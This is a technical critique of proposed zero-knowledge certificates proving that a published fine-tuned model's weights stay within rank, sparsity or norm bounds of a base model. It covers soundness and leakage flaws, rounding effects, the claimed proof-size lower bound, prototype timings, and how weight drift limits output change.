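The publisher commits to the two weight polynomials and to the r pairs. The verifier picks random field elements x and y. The publisher then reveals the value of every committed polynomial at that point, with a short proof that each value is correct. The verifier checks these proofs and that the values satisfy the equation.

For example, a drift with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) has rank 1 because the second row is three times the first. Its polynomial is 1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY, which factors into (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y). At x = 2 and y = 5, the factors are 7 and 11, and both sides equal 77. If the publisher changes the 6 to a 7, the drift has rank 2 and its polynomial no longer factors. If the publisher still commits to the old factors, the two sides differ by XY, so the check passes only if x or y is zero. Modulo 101, this happens at 201 of the 10,201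 possible points, or 1.97%.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability that a publisher passes the check with a false claim, whatever factors it commits to. Let Q be the left side of the equation minus the right side. If the drift has rank above r, Q is not the zero polynomial, because the right side always encodes a matrix of rank at most r. For a d by d′ matrix, the coefficient of each power of Y in Q is a polynomial in X of degree at most d − 1, and at least one of these coefficients is nonzero. A random x is a root of that nonzero coefficient with probability at most (d − 1)/q. If x is not a root, Q(x, Y) is a nonzero polynomial in Y of degree at most d′ − 1, and a random y is a root of it with probability at most (d′ − 1)/q. The total error is therefore at most (d + d′ − 2)/q. In the small example this is 2/101, or 1.98%, just above the true figure.

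For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a prime of at least 2^256, the error is at most 8,190/2^256, which is under 2^−243. The field that Shang and colleagues give as an example, from the elliptic curve BLS12-381, has slightly fewer than 2^255 elements, so the error there is about 2^−242. Private retries, which badly weaken the projection test, are useless when the error is this small.

The argument depends on conditions that the protocol's description leaves implicit. The provider must make the commitment to P_W0, since otherwise the publisher could invent a base model within rank 8 of W*. The commitment scheme must also guarantee that each f_k contains only X and each g_k only Y. If it doesn't, the publisher can commit to the whole drift polynomial as f₁ and to the constant 1 as g₁, and any drift will pass.

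Under those conditions, the verifier's work does not depend on the size of the matrix, unlike in the projection test. For rank 8, the verifier checks 18 opened values and one equation.

### What the opened values give away

Shang and colleagues claim that the rank protocol is zero-knowledge if the commitments are hiding and the opening proofs are zero-knowledge. The claim is wrong, because the publisher reveals P_W*(x, y), a number that depends on the secret weights. A hiding commitment no longer protects a value once the publisher opens it, and a zero-knowledge opening proof only ensures that the proof reveals nothing beyond that value.

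Anyone who suspects that the secret model is a copy of some model W′ can compute P_W′(x, y) and compare it with the revealed value. If the two models differ anywhere in the block, the two values will almost certainly differ. The security proof also fails here, because its simulator picks random polynomials and opens the commitments to values that satisfy the equation. A test with the real weights built in would detect that such a value is fake, and zero knowledge must hold against every efficient test.

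An attacker doesn't always need a complete candidate. If the publisher changed a single weight in the block by δ, the two revealed values, P_W*(x, y) and P_W0(x, y), differ by δx^i y^j, where (i, j) is the position of the changed weight. Anyone can divide this difference by x^i y^j for each of the 16.8 million positions and look for a quotient small enough to be a plausible change. In all likelihood, only the right position gives one.

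Repeated proofs leak more information. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each f_k and g_k has degree at most 4,095, so its values at 4,096 different points determine it. If a publisher used the same pairs to answer a different challenge from each of 4,096 customers, it would reveal the entire drift.

The publisher can repair the protocol by committing to the values instead of revealing them. It puts each value into a new Pedersen commitment, proves that the commitment contains the polynomial's value at the chosen point, and proves that the committed values satisfy the equation. For rank 8, this takes 18 commitments and eight proofs of multiplication. With Pedersen commitments, the additions and subtractions need no extra proofs. *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving that a publisher did LoRA fine-tuning correctly, also keeps the adapter matrices secret. It hides them with Hyrax-style polynomial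 commitments built into sumcheck, an interactive protocol for proving the value of a large sum.

### Rounding a merged adapter

The matrix with rows (0.4, 0.6) and (0.8, 1.2) has rank 1, but rounding its entries to whole numbers gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the rank becomes 2. Multiplying the entries by ten before rounding would keep the rank at 1, because the rows would become (4, 6) and (8, 12). But the entries of a trained adapter BA are sums of products of arbitrary numbers, so rounding leaves a small error in nearly all of them, and the errors follow no low-rank pattern. A finer scale makes the errors smaller, which is enough for a norm bound but not for a rank bound, because an error of one unit in a single entry can raise the rank by as much as an error of a million.

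An extremely fine scale could represent BA exactly, but rounding has usually changed the update already. A publisher that merges an adapter into the base model has to store the sum in the model's own number format, often BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart. A weight that the adapter moves by less than half that distance may round back to its old value, and other weights move by a whole step. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) reports that about two thirds of an adapter's norm disappeared when it was merged into a BF16 language model. Smaller updates lose a larger share. The remaining drift consists of zeros and whole steps, and there is no reason to expect it to have rank 8.

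The loss also affects outputs. In *Sol-H3* (2026), a study of how to speed up a video generator, merging an adapter into BF16 weights changed the model's predictions by 35.26% relative to running the adapter as a separate branch, and altered the timing of a burst of butterflies in one generated video. With merged weights in FP32, the difference was 6.24%. Merging doesn't explain most of that difference, since running the separate branches in FP32 produced a difference of 6.08%. But FP32 also rounds, to 24 significant bits, so even the FP32 merge would probably fail an exact rank test.

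Shang and colleagues use singular values to confirm that the adapted layers in their GPT-2 experiment have "effective rank exactly 8". (The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, and its rank is the number of them that are nonzero.) Effective rank leaves out negligibly small singular values, but these still affect the polynomial equation. The prototype's rank prover spends most of its time on a singular value decomposition, which computes factors in floating-point arithmetic. The product of these factors only approximates the drift, but the finite-field equation requires an exact match. An honest publisher whose drift has exact rank 8 can instead find the factors by Gaussian elimination modulo q. If rounding has pushed the rank above 8, no eight pairs will satisfy the equation.

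The simplest remedy is to leave the adapter unmerged. The publisher commits to B and A as separate fixed-point matrices and defines the published model as W0 plus their product. If B has eight columns, BA has rank at most 8, so the verifier needs only the provider's commitment to W0 and assurance about the dimensions of B and A. The certificate then applies to the unmerged model, which takes extra computation each time someone uses it. It does not cover a merged copy that the publisher serves for speed. The public version of *Sol-H3*, for example, merges the low-rank factors by default, although it can keep them separate.

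A publisher can certify merged weights by proving that they are the correctly rounded sum of W0 and BA. Suppose the entries of W0 and W* are whole multiples of some unit, and the publisher computes BA in units a thousand times finer. It then proves that every entry of 1,000(W* − W0) − BA lies between −500 and 500. Apart from ties, only one whole number satisfies this for each entry of W*, so the publisher cannot hide further changes in the rounding error. This requires a range proof for every weight. BF16 makes the proof more complicated because the gap between adjacent values depends on the size of the weight.

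Training the adapter in whole numbers from the start would avoid rounding. *IntLoRA* (2024) does this to simplify merging for image generators whose weights are already stored as small integers. If the publisher adds an integer product BA to integer weights, the drift is exactly BA, so its rank is at most r. *IntLoRA* also notes that the adapter and the base weights must then share the same scale and offset, which restricts what the adapter can learn.

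### Rank in the field and rank over the rationals

Even an exact proof concerns rank modulo q, which can be lower than the ordinary rank. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 1) and (−1, 10) has rank 2 over the rational numbers. Its determinant is 101, which is zero modulo 101, so its rank modulo 101 is only 1, and the second row is ten times the first.

If entries could be any size, a publisher could choose numbers t_i and v_j and set each entry to t_i·v_j modulo q. The resulting matrix would have rank 1 in the field but generally full rank over the rationals. Weights that large would be useless in a model, though, so the question is how far a publisher can exploit this difference with entries of realistic size.

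If a matrix of weight changes has rank at most 8 modulo a prime q of at least 2^256, its ordinary rank is also at most 8, provided its entries are small enough. If the ordinary rank were 9 or more, some 9 by 9 submatrix would have a nonzero determinant divisible by q. By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of a 9 by 9 matrix with entries of absolute value at most M is at most (3M)^9 in absolute value. This is below 2^256, and so too small to be divisible by q, for M up to 2^26, which at a scale of 2^24 allows any weight to change by up to 4. The limit on M falls quickly as the permitted rank rises, to about 8,000 units for rank 16 and 37 units for rank 32.

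Above those limits, the two ranks can differ slightly. If a drift has rank 64 modulo q and rank 64 + s over the rationals, q^s must divide the nonzero determinant of some (64 + s) × (64 + s) submatrix. With entries up to 2^24, Hadamard's inequality implies that s is at most 7, so a rank-64 certificate guarantees an ordinary rank of at most 71. The policy therefore needs to limit the size of the entries, and the publisher can prove that limit in the same way as a norm bound.

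Dumas and Kaltofen (2014), in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, instead avoid the problem by having the verifier pick the prime at random after the prover has stated the rank. A nonzero determinant of bounded size has a limited number of prime factors, so only a few primes can lower the rank, and the prover cannot know in advance which prime the verifier will pick. This is harder to do in a weight certificate, because a KZG commitment ties the proof to the prime of its elliptic curve.

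### Lower bounds and other rank proofs

The polynomial equation proves only that the rank is at most r. Some or all of the pairs may be zero, so a publisher that changed nothing can still pass. A customer who has paid for a rank-8 adaptation might also want proof that the drift has rank at least 8.

Dumas and Kaltofen designed their certificates for a client who has outsourced a computation and wants to check the answer with less computation than repeating it would take. To prove that a matrix has rank at least r, the prover identifies an r by r submatrix M that it claims is nonsingular (has a nonzero determinant). The verifier sends a random vector b, and the prover returns a vector w for which Mw = b. The prover can always do this if M is nonsingular, but if M is singular, a solution exists only when b lies in a smaller subspace, which happens with probability at most 1/q when the entries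 of b are drawn at random from a field of q elements.

For example, let M have rows (1, 2) and (3, 7), and let b be (5, 4). The prover answers w = (27, −11), and the verifier confirms that 27 − 22 = 5 and 81 − 77 = 4. If the 7 were a 6, a solution would exist only if the second entry of b were three times the first. Modulo 101, a random b meets that condition with probability 1/101.

The client in this setting can see the matrix. In a weight certificate, the publisher would have to commit to w, because w depends on the secret weights, and prove that the equation holds for the committed values. A lower bound on rank needs no limit on the size of the entries, because a determinant that is nonzero modulo q is also nonzero as an ordinary integer.

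Dumas and Kaltofen also show how to prove an upper bound on rank without using factors. The verifier scrambles the rows and columns of the matrix at random, and the prover gives a nonzero vector that the top left (r + 1) by (r + 1) corner maps to zero. If the rank is above r, the scrambled corner is nonsingular with probability at least one half, in which case no such vector exists. Repeating the test reduces the chance of error. This method saves work for someone who can multiply the matrix by a vector quickly, for instance because the matrix is sparse, but a publisher with a known adapter already has the factors.

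Cryptographers have also built digital signatures on proofs about rank. In the MinRank problem, a set of matrices is public, and the secret is a way of combining them into a matrix of low rank. *MIRA* (2023) is a signature scheme in which the signer proves knowledge of such a combination. *RYDE* (2023), which is based on a related problem, uses the same general technique, called MPC-in-the-head. The prover splits its secret into shares for N imaginary parties, simulates them jointly checking the secret, and commits to what each party saw. The verifier then asks to see the records of a few parties, which reveal nothing about the secret but may let the verifier detect an inconsistency.

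With 256 parties, of whom the verifier inspects one, the formula in *MIRA* gives a cheating prover about a 1 in 256 chance of success per round, so reaching 2^−128 takes about 16 rounds. Unlike KZG commitments, the method needs no secret setup number. Its drawback for weight certificates is size, because each record contains a share as long as the secret, and the factors of a rank-8 drift in a 4,096 by 4,096 block contain 65,536 numbers. MinRank also starts from public matrices, so a publisher would still have to connect the proof to its committed weights.

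### Counting changed weights

For sparsity, Shang and colleagues put all n weights of a block in one list. The publisher commits to an indicator list u, with a 1 for each weight it changed and a 0 for the rest, and to a list Δ′ of the changes it declares. It proves that the entries of u add up to at most k and that Δ′ is zero wherever u is zero. To connect Δ′ to the real drift, the publisher sums the entries of W*, W0 and Δ′ using the same random coefficients, and proves that the sum for W* minus the sum for W0 equals the sum for Δ′.

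Suppose the drift of five weights is (0, 3, 0, −2, 0) and k is 2. The indicator is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). If the coefficients are (7, 2, 9, 4, 5), both sides of the check equal 6 − 8 = −2. If the publisher also raises the fifth weight by 1 without declaring it, the real drift gives 3 while Δ′ still gives −2. The check passes only if the fifth coefficient is zero, which has probability 1/q.

This part is sound, but the count is not. Shang and colleagues describe u as binary, but neither version of the paper includes a proof that every entry is 0 or 1. A publisher limited to two changes could change four weights and commit to the indicator (1, 1, 1, −1, 0). The entries add up to 2 and every changed weight has a nonzero entry, so every listed check passes. A publisher could even change all the weights in a block, mark half of them with 1 and half with −1, and prove a count of zero. The soundness proof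 in the revision wrongly assumes that the count and the zero pattern guarantee that u is well formed.

The missing proof is standard. The equation u_i(u_i − 1) = 0 holds only if u_i is 0 or 1, and random coefficients can combine the n equations into one. The publisher must still do work for every weight in the block, but the proof can stay short.

The other difficulty is that the list of random coefficients is as long as the list of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block and a 256-bit field, it takes up 537 megabytes. In the April version, Shang and Chen generate the coefficients from a short seed, so nobody has to send them. As in the projection test, the verifier still has to expand the seed, and a short proof does not by itself remove this work. Attema, Cramer and Fehr, in *Compressing Proofs of k-Out-Of-n Partial Knowledge*, show how to prove a weighted sum of a committed list with communication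 that grows only logarithmically with the list's length, but their verifier has to process all the public coefficients. Shang and colleagues' claim that checking time depends on n only through its logarithm therefore does not hold for the protocol as they describe it.

The claim becomes achievable if the verifier picks one random number x and uses its powers 1, x, x², and so on, instead of n independent coefficients. The weighted sum of a list is then the value at x of the polynomial whose coefficients are the list's entries, and a polynomial commitment lets the verifier check that value without computing each power. The error rises from 1/q to (n − 1)/q, which is still below 2^−232 for a block of 16.8 million weights.

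With powers as coefficients, the publisher can also dispense with the indicator. It commits to k positions p₁, …, p_k and k changes δ₁, …, δ_k before it learns x, and then proves that the drift polynomial at x equals

δ₁x^p₁ + … + δ_k x^p_k

To prove the value of x^p for a secret position p, the publisher commits to the binary digits of p and multiplies the powers in x, x², x⁴, x⁸, … whose corresponding digit is 1. A position in a block of 16.8 million weights has 24 binary digits, so for k = 100 the publisher must prove that 2,400 digits are each 0 or 1, instead of proving this for 16.8 million entries of u. A publisher with fewer than k changes fills the remaining places with zeros, so the proof is the same size regardless of how many weights changed.

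The publisher must keep the sums inside commitments, because disclosing the weighted sum of Δ′ would let anyone locate a single changed weight by division, as in the rank protocol. The revision does not specify whether the publisher discloses this sum or only commits to it.

Rounding affects sparsity in the opposite direction from rank. A weight that the publisher doesn't change has the same encoding in both models, so encoding never adds a change. But two slightly different weights can round to the same encoding, so a certificate at a coarse scale may understate the number of changes. Changing the file format is a bigger problem for honest publishers. If the base model is in FP32 and the publisher saves its version in BF16, nearly every weight changes slightly, and a certificate at a fine scale will count all of these changes.

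### The claimed lower bound on proof size

Shang and colleagues also claim a lower bound on the size of any such proof. Suppose the policy allows a publisher to change up to t of n weights, where t is a fixed fraction of n below one quarter. According to their theorem, the proof must then have size Ω(n), meaning it grows at least in proportion to n. The theorem applies to statistical soundness, which holds even against a publisher with unlimited computing power. They conclude that short proofs in this setting require structured drift, such as low-rank drift. But the drift they call unstructured is their own sparse class, with k set to a fraction of n.

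Shang and colleagues draw on communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. In their setup, Alice holds a list x, Bob holds a list y, and they want to know whether the lists differ in at most t places or in at least 3t. Alice treats x as the base model, runs the prover and sends the proof to Bob, who treats y as the published model and runs the verifier. If the proof were short, Alice and Bob could solve the problem with a short message, which Shang and colleagues say is impossible.

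Alice cannot carry out her part, because the prover needs both W0 and W* and she doesn't have y. In the April version Bob runs the prover, but he doesn't have x. That version also lets the verifier see both models, so it can count the differences itself and needs no proof. A publisher is like a third person who sees both lists and offers a hint, and a limit on messages from Alice alone doesn't bound the length of that hint.

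The cited result doesn't support the claim about messages either. Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar (2008), in *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance*, prove a linear bound for a much finer distinction, between lists that differ in at most n/2 − √n places and lists that differ in at least n/2 + √n. They also mention an algorithm that distinguishes d differences from (1 + ε)d using a number of bits proportional to 1/ε², whatever d is. Distinguishing t differences from 3t corresponds to ε = 2, so a constant number of bits is enough.

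For example, Alice and Bob can compare two lists of bits by using shared random numbers to pick a subset of positions, including each with probability 1/(2t). Alice tells Bob whether the sum of her bits in those positions is odd or even, and Bob checks whether his sum matches. If the lists differ in t places, the answers disagree about 32% of the time. If they differ in 3t places, the answers disagree about 48% of the time. With about 200 such bits from Alice, each for a new random subset, Bob can tell the two cases apart with a 1% chance of error, even if the lists have billions of entries.

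A linear bound does hold under stricter limits on error. *One-sided error communication complexity of Gap Hamming Distance* (Klenin and Kozachinskiy, 2016) studies protocols that may mistake distant lists for close ones but never the reverse. It shows that distinguishing distances of at most L from distances of at least U takes a message of length at least of order L²/U, which is t/3 here and so proportional to n. *Lower bounds on the Deterministic and Quantum Communication Complexity of Hamming-Distance Problems* (Ambainis, Gasarch and colleagues) shows that, without randomness, deciding whether two strings differ in at most a given number of places takes at least n − 2 bits. The one-sided case is relevant because the definition of fine-tuning integrity requires a compliant publisher to pass every time. But the theorem explicitly allows constant errors on both sides, and even with a better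 communication bound, Alice would still lack the input she needs to run the prover.

Even a correct version of the theorem would not restrict weight certificates in practice, because they need to be sound only against publishers with feasible computing power. Shang and Chen concede in the April version that the bound does not apply to computationally sound succinct proofs. A general-purpose zkSNARK can give a short proof of any property of the drift that a computer can check efficiently, with or without algebraic structure. The revision compares the norm test with one such system, Groth16, whose proofs are 192 bytes for any block size. A verifier could therefore require an unusual policy, such as a different limit for every row of a matrix, without making the proof longer. The publisher would need more time to generate the proof, so specialised protocols have to show an advantage in proving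 time.

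## What the prototypes measured

Shang and colleagues claim such an advantage, reporting in the revision that their norm proof takes about 19 seconds and a Groth16 circuit for the same bound takes about 11 hours, roughly 2,000 times as long. However, the prototype that took 19 seconds leaves out much of the cryptography, and the Groth16 time depends heavily on what the circuit has to check. The times for complete norm proofs from federated learning, scaled up to a comparable block, fall between these two.

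### A prototype without pairings

Shang and colleagues ran the revised prototype, a Python program, on an Apple M-series computer with 16 GB of memory. The program commits to lists of weights with SHA-256 hash trees, and its rank proofs use a simulated interface instead of real KZG commitments. The test blocks range from 1,024 by 1,024 (1 million weights) to 8,192 by 8,192 (67 million weights). A norm proof is about 67 KB, a rank proof 2.2 KB and a sparsity proof 15 KB.

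The size of the rank proof is believable. For rank 8, the publisher sends about 18 commitments of 48 bytes, 18 values of 32 bytes and 18 opening proofs of 48 bytes, a total of 2.3 KB. A simulation can get sizes right because it only has to produce strings of the correct length.

The largest test covers GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 73 blocks. The proof is 1.7 MB and takes 6.2 minutes to generate. GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with four attention matrices and two feedforward matrices, which makes 73 with the table of word embeddings. If the 48 attention matrices get rank proofs, the 24 feedforward matrices norm proofs and the embeddings a sparsity proof, the sizes add up to 1,729 KB, consistent with the reported total. If this breakdown is right, the proof doesn't cover the normalisation layers, the biases or the position embeddings, so a publisher could change them freely. Adding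 norm proofs for the 25 normalisation layers alone would double the total size.

The GPT-2 timing for the embedding table also looks wrong. It is 12.4 seconds, exactly the time reported for a 2,048 by 2,048 block, but the table has about nine times as many entries. If proof time grows in proportion to the number of entries, the table should take nearly two minutes and the whole certificate about eight.

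The prototype verifies a rank proof in 0.02 ms, the clearest sign that it omits the pairings a verifier must compute to check a KZG opening. Pairings are operations on elliptic-curve points that let the verifier test a multiplication between committed values. A Groth16 verifier computes three or four of them. *ShadowPath* (2026), a system for privately checking the status of digital credentials, reports a median Groth16 verification time of 3.70 ms for its smaller circuit, and Shang and colleagues list 3.2 ms for their own baseline. One pairing therefore takes roughly a millisecond. Even a library several times faster could not finish one in 0.02 ms, which is about long enough for Python to compute a few hashes and the eight products in the rank equation.

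The simulation also saves the prover work. To open the polynomial of a 4,096 by 4,096 block, a publisher must combine 16.8 million group elements, each raised to its own power. This takes about 360 million group multiplications by the formula Ma and colleagues give for the fastest common algorithm.

The norm proofs have a different gap, which comes from committing to the weights with a hash tree. The tree lets a publisher reveal single entries with little computation, but hashes cannot be added up, so it gives no direct way to prove that a hidden number is the signed sum of 16.8 million hidden entries. The publisher would have to either prove that it computed the hashes correctly, which takes far more work than the projection test itself, or commit to the weights in another way. The reported times are therefore best read as the time for the ordinary arithmetic (signed sums, matrix factors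 and hashing), which is a lower limit on the time a real certificate would take.

In the April version, Shang and Chen instead report using a real KZG library on a server with a 32-core processor, an A100 GPU and 512 GB of memory. Checking one rank proof took 5 ms, which is plausible for a few pairings and 250 times the figure in the revision. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, they report 8.2 minutes of proving, a 3.8 MB proof and 310 ms of verification. The verification time is hard to reconcile with their statement that the certificate combines thousands of block proofs. At 5 ms each, 62 rank proofs can be checked in 310 ms, or about 480 if batching and the other optimisations reduce the time by the full factor of 7.8 that they claim. They also say a general-purpose proof for the same model would exceed 1 GB, although Groth16, a general-purpose system, produces proofs of 192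 bytes.

### The attack trials

Shang and colleagues also tested whether the prototype detects violations. In one set of trials in the revision, the norm test rejected 498 of 500 drifts of norm 1.5ε, spread evenly over the weights.

The test in the paper would reject about 63. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, the threshold is 4.40ε, which is 2.93 standard deviations of the signed sums when the norm is 1.5ε. Each measurement has a 0.34% chance of exceeding the threshold in either direction. The chance that all 40 stay within it is 0.9966^40, or about 87%, so the test rejects about 13% of the time.

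Sampling error cannot explain the difference between 13% and 99.6%, so the program that produced the figure of 498 did not run the described test with the stated parameters. Other settings do not explain the difference well either. A threshold of about 2.3ε would give the reported rate, but the test would then reject about 60% of drifts of norm exactly ε, which the policy allows. With the threshold from the paper's formula, a rate of 99.6% requires about 50,000 measurements. Even the 8,478 measurements that the revision prescribes for ε = 0.05 would detect only 89% of the 500 drifts. A test on the sum of 40 squares would detect about 88%, and calculating the norm directly would detect all 500.

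Evenly spread drifts are also an easy case, because the described test always accepts a drift of 1.5ε concentrated in one weight. Trials with random violations measure how often a test detects accidental violations, but they don't measure how well it withstands a publisher that looks for its weaknesses.

Shang and Chen also say in the April version that their experiments confirm the 2^−30 error rate for norms and a miss rate below 10^−10 for sparsity violations. If a test misses nothing in N trials, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 3/N. Confirming a rate of 10^−10 would therefore take 30 billion trials, or more than eight years of verification at the 9 ms they report for checking one sparsity proof. The rates must come from the theorems, so they are not evidence that the theorems are right.

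### What complete norm proofs cost

Researchers in federated learning have built and timed norm proofs with real commitments. Their models are small, but the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the prototypes can be roughly compared at the size of one 4,096 by 4,096 block.

| System | Method | Weights | Machine | Client's time | Scaled to 16.8 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
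| RoFL (Lycklama and colleagues) | exact, with range proofs | 262,000 | 16 virtual CPUs | 157 s | 2.8 hours |
| RiseFL (Zhu and colleagues) | 1,000 projections | 1 million | one thread, Intel i7-8550U | 79 s | 22 minutes |
| Armadillo (Ma and colleagues) | exact, with four squares | about 16,000 | one thread, Apple M4 | 2.1 s | 35 minutes |

The RiseFL time includes 48 seconds for committing to the update, while the other two times cover only the proof. The scaled times also assume the computer has enough memory. Zhu and colleagues ran RoFL and ACORN, another system with exact norm proofs, on a computer with 16 GB of memory, and both ran out at a million weights. Ma and colleagues say that large language models are outside Armadillo's scope.

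Armadillo is the fairest comparison for the revised prototype because both ran on Apple computers with 16 GB of memory. GPT-2's 24 feedforward matrices contain 56.6 million weights, and exact norm proofs at Armadillo's speed would take about two hours on one thread. Shang and colleagues report 6.2 minutes for all 73 blocks. More threads would narrow the gap. However, Armadillo proves the exact bound, while the prototype's 40 measurements would leave a wide margin even after the repair.

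A RoFL server takes 19 to 20 seconds to check each client's proofs for 262,000 weights. It receives 75 MB from each client, mostly commitments to individual weights and their squares. An Armadillo client's commitments and proofs total 41 to 43 KB at every size tested. The Armadillo server checks many clients' proofs together, so each additional client with 16,000 weights adds about 15 ms.

RiseFL's server takes 1,338 seconds for 100 clients with a million weights each. It spends 653 of those seconds preparing the random vectors for use with the commitments. This step takes the same time however many clients take part, so a verifier checking a single certificate would still need about 11 minutes. The verifier could save much of that time by letting the publisher do the preparation and checking the results in one batch. RiseFL's clients already check the server's results this way, in case the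 server is dishonest.

### The Groth16 baseline and newer provers

Groth16 works on a list of constraints, each containing one multiplication. In *ShadowPath*, a circuit with 74,649 constraints takes 2.11 seconds to prove, or about 35,000 constraints per second. At that speed, a prover could handle 1.4 billion constraints in 11 hours, about 21 for each weight of the largest test block. Squaring a drift entry takes one constraint and a simple range proof takes one per bit, so the reported time is reasonable for a circuit that does both. Few constraints would be left for checking that the entries match the commitments.

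That check can take most of the proving time. Lycklama and colleagues used Groth16 to prove that 8,192 committed numbers each fit in 8 bits. With the elliptic-curve commitments that RoFL uses, proving took 610 seconds, because the circuit had to reproduce the curve arithmetic. Replacing those commitments with a lattice-based encryption scheme cut the time to 208 seconds. Bulletproofs, which work on the elliptic-curve commitments directly, needed only 5.5 seconds for the same bound, but the proof was about 1 MB instead of 192 bytes. At 610 seconds per 8,192 weights, a 4,096 by 4,096 block would take about two weeks. If the circuit contained only the squares, the block would take about eight minutes at the speed measured in *ShadowPath*, so a single Groth16 time is a poor measure of how hard a norm bound is to prove.

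Newer general-purpose provers avoid much of this cost with sumcheck, which suits a norm bound well because the squared norm is a large sum. Suppose a publisher wants to prove that the squares of the drift (3, 0, 4, 5) sum to 50. It splits the list into (3, 0) and (4, 5) and joins the matching entries by straight lines, 3 + X and 5X. It then sends the polynomial g(X) = (3 + X)² + (5X)². The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 9 + 41 = 50 and picks a random value, say X = 2. The list shrinks to (5, 10), and its squares must now sum to g(2) = 125. In the next round the line is 5 + 5Y, and the verifier confirms that 25 + 100 = 125. If it picks Y = 3, a single number remains, 20, which it checks against the commitment with one opening. (A zero-knowledge version has to mask these messages.)

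A block of 16.8 million weights takes 24 such rounds. The list halves each round, so the total work is only about twice that of the first round. *zkDuel* (2026), a study of sumcheck on graphics processors, explains that the method suits this hardware because the processor can work on many entries of the list in parallel within a round.

The timings in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) suggest how fast a norm proof could run on a GPU. Sable proves that a committed language model produced a particular text. For its longest test, it commits to about 600 billion field elements and proves them consistent in 398 seconds on one GPU, or 1.5 billion elements per second, along with a similar number of table lookups. Its field has only 31 bits, so a norm circuit would have to split each drift entry into pieces of about 8 bits and add up their products in groups of at most 16,384 to prevent wraparound. Ten committed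 elements per weight should be enough for this. At that rate, the largest block in the revision would take about half a second, and a 7-billion-parameter model about 47 seconds. These are rough estimates, because Solberg did not time a norm proof. Even if they are too low by a factor of 20, the largest block would take nine seconds on that GPU, less than the 19 seconds of a prototype that leaves out much of the cryptography.

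Such a prover also removes the main reason to use a projection test, because squaring adds little work in sumcheck, while 40 signed sums require 40 passes over the weights.

The commitments are less of a problem too. Sable also commits with a hash tree, but over an encoded version of the weights that supports sumcheck openings, so the prover doesn't have to prove any hashes. If a policy required an ordinary hash tree over the raw weights, the publisher could prove the hashes separately. Solberg measured the constraint part of such a proof at 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte step of the BLAKE3 hash function. At that rate, the constraint part would take about three seconds for a 4,096 by 4,096 block of 32-bit numbers.

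Sable cannot currently produce a weight certificate because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs reopening the same commitment would expose a secret model's weights. The proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 MiB, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core, though a norm proof has far fewer elements to cover. This kind of prover can be made to hide the weights. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system developed concurrently at Anthropic, whose proofs conceal the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model and are about 18.8 MB each.

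## What theory lets a weight bound say about behaviour

A verifier usually wants to know how far the published model's answers can differ from the base model's, even if the publisher has proved exactly, for every matrix, that the drift from the base weights is small. For simple networks, a norm bound on the drift implies a limit on the change in output, but in deep networks this limit is usually too loose to be useful. Bounds on rank and sparsity limit how much information a publisher can put into the model, but they imply no limit on the change in output, because a drift of rank 1, or even a change to a single weight, can be of any size.

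Shang and colleagues note that if a network's output changes by at most K times the change in its weights, a weight drift of norm ε changes the output by at most Kε. They acknowledge that this bound can be conservative. How conservative it is depends on K, which grows quickly with depth.

### From drift to output

In a network of L layers without biases, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function to every number in the result. We assume that this function maps zero to zero and is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two numbers. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has both properties. We also assume that every base matrix has spectral norm at most s and every drift has spectral norm at most ε.

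In the base model, a signal grows by a factor of at most s per layer, so after i layers its length is at most s^i‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Let e_i be the distance between the two models' signals after i layers. The next layer adds to this distance in two ways. The published matrix, whose norm is at most s + ε, stretches the distance that already exists, and the drift acts on the base model's signal. Therefore

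e_{i+1} ≤ (s + ε)e_i + εs^i‖x‖

The distance starts at zero, is at most ε‖x‖ after one layer, and after L layers satisfies

e_L ≤ ((s + ε)^L − s^L)‖x‖

With 12 layers, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.1^12 − 2^12, or about 3,260 times the length of the input. The base model's own output is at most 4,096 times as long as the input. A drift of 5% per layer could therefore change the output by up to about 80% of the base output's maximum length.

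| Layers | s | ε | Greatest change in output | Greatest base output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.1 | 3,260 | 4,096 | 80% |
| 12 | 2 | 0.001 | 24.6 | 4,096 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.14 | 1 | 214% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 | 33% |

(Outputs are for an input of length 1.)

The ratio is close to Lε/s when Lε/s is small, so keeping it small requires ε far below s/L. A small ratio isn't enough if s is well above 1, because real outputs are usually much shorter than the greatest possible one. In the second row, the drift limit is 24.6 and the greatest possible output length is 4,096. If the base model's actual output has length 10, the drift could replace it completely.

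For a classifier, which outputs the class with the highest score, the limit can guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. If the list of scores moves by at most D, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2·D. With 12 layers, s = 1 and ε = 0.001, the predicted class for an input of length 1 cannot change if the highest score leads the second-highest by more than 0.017. With s = 2 and ε = 0.1, the lead would have to exceed 4,610, and the largest lead such a network could have is 5,793.

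The formula is the tightest bound that the norms of the weights alone can give. A ReLU network with positive inputs reaches it exactly if every base matrix multiplies its input by s and every drift adds ε to that factor. In a trained network, the directions that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next layer stretches most, so the true maximum is lower, but it is hard to find. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that even computing a network's exact sensitivity to its input is computationally hard, so researchers use looser upper bounds.

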